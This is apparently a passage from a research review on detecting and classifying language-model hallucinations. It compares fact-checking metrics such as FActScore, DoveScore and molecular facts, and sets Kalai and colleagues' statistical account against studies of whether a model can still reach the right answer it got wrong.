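| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
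| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than chance, even when the story's events were in almost completely reverse order. The same model did clearly better when given both texts in full, though still not well.

DoveScore is the researchers' own method. It separates *event facts*, such as somebody resigning, from *descriptive facts*, such as an octopus having three hearts. After checking each fact, it has a model list the correct events twice, in the order of the source and in the order of the summary, and compares the lists:

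DoveScore = α · S_E · S_O + (1 − α) · S_D

S_E and S_D are the shares of event facts and descriptive facts that are correct. α is the share of all facts that are events, and S_O is 1 minus the degree of shuffling between the two lists. For example, a summary might have eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but with 35% of the event pairs in the wrong order. Its FActScore would be 100%, while its DoveScore would be 0.8 × 1 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 1, or 72%.

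This raised the AUROC by about 0.15 over FActScore and 0.09 over AlignScore, the best earlier method that checks a text in parts. But it was only 0.01 better than having GPT-4o-mini read everything, and slightly worse at the extreme level. The sorting is probably the weak point, because a correct summary also loses points if the model misorders a long list of events.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the open models had at most 70 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 family, the average score rose from 0.51 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.63 at 32 billion, so a much stronger current model might do well. Style may also have affected the scores, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the false summaries while people wrote the original correct ones.

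### False or only misleading?

Zheng and colleagues describe their reordered stories as distorting causes without introducing any falsehood, but the reordering does seem to introduce one. In their example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and she then goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence. It in effect states that Mike became violent after Amy went out with John, which is false. Readers may or may not also infer that the outing caused the violence.

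Some texts mislead without stating a false relation between facts. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) presents a benchmark of such texts, drawn from news previews that give a wrong impression because of what they omit. A headline might truthfully report that a mayor dismissed ten officials but leave out that all ten had taken bribes. A checker that only examines relations between facts would find nothing wrong, because the problem appears only in comparison with the full article.

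One way to tell a recombination from a text that is only misleading is to write the suspected relation as a separate sentence and ask whether the text asserts it. The Hanley biography uses one name and "he" throughout, so it asserts that the swimmer and the dead man are the same person, which makes it a recombination. Two true sentences side by side may be misleading without being false if no word such as "then" or "because" links them and no story sets their order. Counting such texts as recombinations would overstate how common the error is and how often checkers miss it.

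### Why a better check of each piece doesn't help

FActScore calculates its score only from the list of atomic facts, so two texts that split into the same list get the same score, even if they arrange or group the facts differently. If every fact is true, a perfect check would give both texts 100%. The method's failure on MontageLie therefore follows from its design, and replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger model wouldn't fix it unless that model also split the text differently.

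The method can still catch some recombinations. "Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia" can't be split into smaller true statements, so a check against Wikipedia will catch it. The method misses recombinations in which the false relation is between separate pieces, including merged identities, false order, false causes and some wrong dates. A model could therefore improve its FActScore by getting individual facts right while still joining them wrongly.

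Splitting also loses relations by accident. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 451 facts that a popular splitter had extracted from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. About 13% were incomplete. In one case, the splitter kept the claim that gold could lose 20–50% of its price but dropped the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. Of the incomplete facts, 51% lacked a condition and 38% had an ambiguous name or term. The splitter also left out an average of 1.24 links of time, cause or condition per answer, while extracting about 24.5 facts. These omissions are few, but if an omitted link is false, it can't count against the text because it never reaches the checker.

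Their remedy uses three language models to look for incomplete facts and missing links, then rewrites the facts or adds one that states the link. This reduced missing links by 37%. Other splitters now include similar steps. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) identifies relationships before dividing a sentence, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison.

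### Does context in each claim solve the problem?

One reply is that the pieces are too small. If the splitter wrote "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970", an ordinary check would find the error. Gunjal and Durrett develop this idea as *molecular facts*, which should contain enough context to mean the same thing on their own as in the text, and as little extra information as possible.

The second condition matters because every added detail also needs support. Ann Jansson is a Swedish footballer who shares her name with an athlete. The claim "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal in 1986" is enough to tell them apart. If the claim also gave her date of birth and club, a good source that didn't mention those details would no longer support it.

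They tested this on 726 claims from the biographies that Chiang and Lee had collected. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Form of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7 | 77.5 | 22.4 |
| Simple added context | 76.2 | 84.3 | 33.6 |
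| Cautious added context | 73.4 | 81.3 | 31.9 |
| Molecular | 74.7 | 81.5 | 38.8 |

Context helps, but even with molecular facts, the checker reached the right verdict on fewer than four in ten unsupported claims, the ones a fact-checker most needs to catch. The checker was a small model, and a stronger one might do better with the same claims.

Adding context also creates problems. In two of the three versions, it roughly doubled the length of the claims, from under 8 words to about 15. When a claim contains several facts, a single error makes the whole claim false, and the checker can't show which fact is wrong. In a separate experiment, the researchers judged that this could affect between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims, depending on the method, so a long answer with dozens of claims could have several with this problem. In a sample of 25 molecular facts, about a quarter still contained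 too much information and another quarter were still ambiguous. The method also relies on a language model to detect when several people share a name, which it is least likely to do when all of them are obscure.

Above all, clarifying a claim's subject doesn't restore a missing relation. "Mount Fuji, the volcano in Japan, is the country's highest mountain" is unambiguous, but it still omits the false "because". *SoK*, a survey by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), makes the broader point that adding context settles what the words refer to, but not necessarily the period, population or measure needed to check a claim. The field also has no criterion for when this step has been done correctly. A splitter could preserve every relation by putting the whole text into every claim, but then the text would no longer be split.

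### Checkers that keep relations together

Newer methods try to keep the small pieces and their connections at the same time. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, write a fact as a triple with *qualifiers* for details such as time, place and cause. The false claim about Curie would become

(Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry), with the qualifier (year, 1903)

The checker judges the triple and its qualifiers together, then marks the part that is wrong. Here it should mark the year, and the claim would score one out of two. This avoids both a misleading 100% and a zero that doesn't show what was right.

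TriQua's scores for 157 biographies by ChatGPT differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for the closest competing methods. But the human scores only measure the share of atomic facts that are supported. They leave out false relations between facts, so agreement with them can't show that a method catches those errors.

A second test used short, complex claims and supplied the evidence for each. With the largest Qwen3.5 model as the checker, TriQua's F1 score was 85.9, compared with 81.1 for plain triples and 86.2 for checking each claim whole. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, whole-claim checking led TriQua by more (87.6 against 83.5). One reason is that TriQua rejects a claim if any part fails the check, so it rejects more true claims. There seems to be little reason to split a short claim when its evidence is supplied.

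*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only when that seems necessary. It draws a graph of the entities in the sentence, with a line between any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three steps apart, a language model checks the sentence whole. Otherwise the model checks each connection separately, with the full sentence as context, and searches again for evidence on any connection it couldn't settle.

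The researchers compared ElementCheck with two other methods on 2,468 sentences, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. When the checker chose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", ElementCheck's accuracy, averaged over the three labels, was 57%, compared with 52% for VeriScore, a method that splits text into fuller claims. When the checker only had to separate supported sentences from the rest, both methods scored about 74%. Keeping the sentence therefore seems to help the checker recognise refuted sentences more than it helps it flag sentences that aren't supported. ElementCheck also used about 26 model calls per answer, while VeriScore used 45.

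However, the method processes one sentence at a time, and according to the paper, it only partly covers causal claims and evidence spread over several paragraphs. If Dick Hanley's birth and death are mentioned in different sentences, each sentence could still pass.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses probability to connect statements. It treats each atomic fact and each retrieved passage as either true or false with some probability, and encodes how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each fact. In its example, one passage supports a fact with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9, so the fact has a probability of 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59.

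With Llama 3.1 70B on human-labelled biographies, this reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore. Most of the gain came from comparing each fact with all the passages instead of only those retrieved for it. Links between passages improved the score very little and require much more computation. With 20 facts and 60 passages, they could add as many as 3,600 comparisons to the 1,200 between facts and passages.

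FactReasoner does not include links between one fact in the text and another, and these recombinations occur in those links. The same mathematics could include them, for example by making two facts about "Dick Hanley" less likely to be true together if their support comes from pages about different men. Someone would still have to work out which facts the text presents as connected, as D-FActScore does with its groups.

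### How recent models do

The published results for MontageLie stop at models from early 2025, but newer benchmarks include similar errors. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries of novels. Errors about time and causes tended to be the hardest for every model to find. GPT-5.2-chat found 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of those about time. The benchmark scores each type of error separately, which matters because a model can correctly flag a summary after noticing one error and miss all the others.

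*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) found that wrong relations were harder to detect than wrong entities in every setting, across several languages. In answers to questions, frontier models generally recognised 70–85% of wrong relations, compared with 60–75% for strong open models. This fits the pattern that a checker finds a wrong name more easily than a wrong connection between the right names, though it doesn't quite compare inventions with recombinations, since a wrong entity can be a real one in the wrong place.

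In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which covers both altered facts and made-up entities, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected errors with about 84% accuracy, while most other models scored between 50% and 70%. Nearly all of them did much worse when they also had to mark the exact words that were wrong or supply a correction. Stronger models were generally more likely to express uncertainty about made-up entities, but expressing uncertainty is less useful when the error is a false relation between familiar things.

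## Would another way of sorting errors explain the evidence better?

There is a good case that recombination isn't a useful category. On this view, a model goes wrong because it never learned a fact or can't retrieve it, and whether the wrong answer is a real thing depends mostly on the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins with two examples about Adam Kalai himself. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for his birthday, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. Three chatbots each gave a different wrong title for his dissertation. The dates are real and the titles are apparently made up, but the errors probably have the same cause, since little training text mentions either fact.

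### Errors as failed classification

Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are plausible falsehoods drawn at random. A model's probabilities can serve as a classifier for this test. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

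error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in classification − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the probability those statements have in the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

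The classifier can fail in two ways, and each leads to false output. If the model gives a falsehood a high probability, it will sometimes generate that falsehood. If it gives a true statement too little probability, the remaining probability goes to other statements, and falsehoods usually far outnumber truths. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is only 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of birthday claims will therefore state a wrong birthday at least 19.5% of the time.

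For facts that follow no pattern, they derive a second bound:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose fact appears only once. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If 20% of a billion examples are birthdays that appear once, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point, so a well-calibrated model will make errors at least 19% of the time. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how often something new would turn up.

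None of this requires distinguishing real parts from invented ones. The set can include both wrong dates and nonexistent books, because the formulas use only the number of falsehoods.

### Why models don't just decline

The bounds apply only to calibrated models, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Chat training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improved the expected score.

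They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. If a model answers with confidence *p*, its expected score is then *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also criticizes accuracy-based tests for rewarding guesses.

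Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that better incentives can't help because a transformer has no internal basis for recognising what it doesn't know. That is hard to reconcile with the steering experiments, in which changing models' hidden states changed how often they declined to answer.

### Errors about popular subjects

The theory explains errors about obscure facts best. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. But in the test by Cheang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B incorrectly answered about half of the questions about the most-viewed people. Some of those errors fit the theory, because a celebrity's mother may be obscure. The associated hallucinations fit less well, because they depended strongly on what the model had learned about the person.

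Knowledge overshadowing is even harder to explain by counting how often a fact appears. In the experiment with five Dubai facts and one Istanbul fact, each event had its own statement, so the Istanbul fact was no rarer than any single Dubai fact. The model did worse on it because the other facts shared an answer. The second bound excludes this kind of interference because it assumes that every answer is random and independent of the others.

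Kalai and colleagues list further causes of error, including models that fit the facts poorly, unusual questions and falsehoods in the training text. A model that applies a common pattern too widely could count as a poor fit. But their theory wouldn't predict Dubai as the wrong answer, or that adding more mentions of Dubai would make the error more likely.

### Facts that a model has learned but can't recall

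Another way to sort errors is by whether the model can reach the right answer, instead of by whether the parts are real or invented. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, getting each right more than half the time. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for instance by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

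GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they couldn't reason first. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 in recall. With reasoning, the models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

The passages averaged over 100 words and may have helped models guess, so the storage figures could be somewhat high. Wikipedia facts also tend to appear in many places, so they are a poor test of what happens to facts that appear only once in the training data. For widely repeated facts, though, missing knowledge seems to explain rather few of recent models' errors.

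Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, had already separated the two causes in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each trivia question six times. If a model never got it right, they attributed the error to ignorance. If it was right all six times, they changed the text before the question, for example by adding a persona or some wrong answers to other questions. The models then got 4% to 24% of these questions wrong. Even an instruction to be truthful could cause an error. After one such instruction, Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

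A further instruction to be factual regardless of problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but about 1% to 3% of those from ignorance. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the researchers put errors in the first group when another prompt produced the right answer. *HACK* provides a somewhat better test by changing the models' hidden states instead of the prompt. This intervention corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowing the answer and 5% to 7% of those from ignorance.

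*HACK* also measures certainty. Models were highly certain of between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers they gave despite knowing the right one, depending on the model and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had used the same three checks to find such errors: the model knows the answer, gives a wrong one, and is certain of it. In *HACK*, these errors were more likely than other errors to recur under a different prompt. A self-consistent error, which never varies when someone repeats the question, can still disappear when the wording changes.

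### Asking the same question in many ways

Kim and colleagues developed the most complete version of this approach. For each question, they made 30 paraphrases that added no hints, and combined them with different instructions and five sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if any variation produces the right answer. If none does, they call it a confabulation when no response expresses doubt, and *expressed uncertainty* when at least one does. They don't count expressed uncertainty as a hallucination.

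The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

The researchers applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. About ten paraphrases were enough to make the labels fairly stable. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in each category.

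| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62 | 36 | 2 |
| One added instruction allows "I don't know" | 64 | 4 | 32 |

The drop in confabulations shows that, in most of these cases, the model would admit doubt at least once if an instruction invited it to. The steady share of semantic illusions is less informative because extra instructions can never reduce it. A single right answer is enough for that label, however often the model admits doubt elsewhere.

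A lucky guess can also look like accessible knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthplace and picks at random each time from 20 likely cities, including the right one. Over 30 attempts, it has a 79% chance of naming the right city at least once, and its error would then count as a semantic illusion. A model that makes up dissertation titles has almost no chance of hitting the right one. The test may therefore label guesses with real parts as reachable and inventions as unreachable, even when the model knows equally little in both cases.

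Luck probably doesn't account for most of the labels. As the researchers added paraphrases, the share of confabulations that were reclassified as semantic illusions levelled off at around a quarter, whereas it would have kept rising if luck were the cause. But semantic illusions were often close to the boundary with confabulations. For a typical one, Llama answered only 13% of the paraphrases correctly, and Gemma 17%.

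### Fourteen methods, sorted by error

Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original questions. Some methods act while the model generates its answer, some check the finished answer, and some bring in outside knowledge. The table gives average percentages for the seven that rely on signs of uncertainty. "Corrected" is the share of flagged errors that a method turned into right answers.

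| Result | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer only | 35.6 | 34.2 | 22.9 |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 35.9 | 50.4 | 30.8 |
| Corrected, answer only | 29.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 30.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The difference in correction is much larger than the variation between methods. Kim and colleagues point out that it doesn't follow by definition, because they used the paraphrases only to assign labels. That is mostly fair, but the models could already give the right answer for every semantic illusion, so almost any disturbance might sometimes lead them to give it.

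The differences in detection are much less certain. The standard deviation of miss rates across methods was more than 20 points, and under the answer-only instructions the detectors missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions. Across all 14 methods, detection of confabulations was about 6% lower. The clearest result is that detectors flagged expressed uncertainty most readily, so a detector could score well largely by flagging answers that already express doubt.

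Only outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. It corrected semantic illusions more often, even though the model could already reach those answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacked the fact the model needed.

### Combining the two ways of sorting

Kim and colleagues did not record whether wrong answers named real or invented things. The two distinctions can be combined, and examples exist for all four combinations:

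| | Right answer reachable | Right answer apparently not reachable |
|---|---|---|
| **Real parts** | Mistral-7B puts the Java Trench in the Pacific, but gives the Indian Ocean under another prompt. | DeepSeek-V3 gives three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. |
| **Invented parts** | GPT-OSS gives a location for a made-up thing, but denies that it exists when asked directly. | ChatGPT makes up a title for Kalai's dissertation. |

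The right-hand column is tentative because nobody tried ten paraphrases of the questions about Kalai's birthday or dissertation. The GPT-OSS example also fits the test only loosely, since "Does it exist?" isn't a paraphrase of "Where is it?", though the answer to one should settle the other.

The Java Trench error and the guesses about Kalai's birthday both have real parts, but reachability separates them. It doesn't always separate recall from guessing, though. A model might have learned a lot about a physicist but not her birthplace, and answer with the city where she worked. That answer could be an associated hallucination, because it would draw on what the model had learned about her, yet paraphrasing the question would produce the right answer only by luck.

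### What each way of sorting predicts

| | If real or invented parts matter | If reachability matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Rephrasing** | No clear prediction | It corrects only reachable errors. |
| **Retrieval** | Looking up each part exposes inventions, but recombinations require a check of the relation. | It helps most when the answer is unreachable. |
| **Refusal** | It prevents inventions about unfamiliar names better than false details about famous people. | Models decline mainly when they can't reach the answer. |
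| **Detection** | Recombinations are harder to detect. | Checks for agreement find reachable errors, but miss unreachable ones that never vary. |

Reachability best explains when rephrasing and similar low-effort corrections work. Simhi and colleagues, *HACK*, and Kim and colleagues each found in experiments that such methods mostly help when the model can already produce the answer. Nobody has compared how often rephrasing corrects recombinations and inventions. Overshadowing gives some reason to expect the rates to differ, because new wording might draw attention to the condition the model neglected.

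Neither prediction does very well for retrieval. Outside knowledge corrected more reachable errors than unreachable ones. In the tests with planted legal errors, recombinations were harder to find than inventions mainly when checking them required reading the decision.

The evidence on refusal tentatively supports both views. When the instructions allowed it, most confabulations were replaced at least once by an admission of doubt, as the reachability view predicts. The link between refusal rates for nonexistent and rare things fits the idea that unfamiliar names trigger refusals, but the prediction about famous people is untested.

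The tests that separate contradictions from fabrications give conflicting results on which is harder to detect. Kim and colleagues found only small and variable differences between reachable and unreachable errors under the answer-only instructions. The type of signal a detector used made more difference. Detectors based on hidden states caught more confabulations than semantic illusions, but detectors that check the model's words did not.

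A direct test would classify each error both as a recombination or an invention and as reachable or not. It could use questions about papers by particular researchers, with ten paraphrases of each question. Lucky guesses would be rare for both recombinations and inventions. If only reachability matters, a given method should correct recombinations and inventions equally often among reachable errors. If a gap remains, knowing whether the parts are real helps predict which errors the method will correct, even after accounting for reachability.
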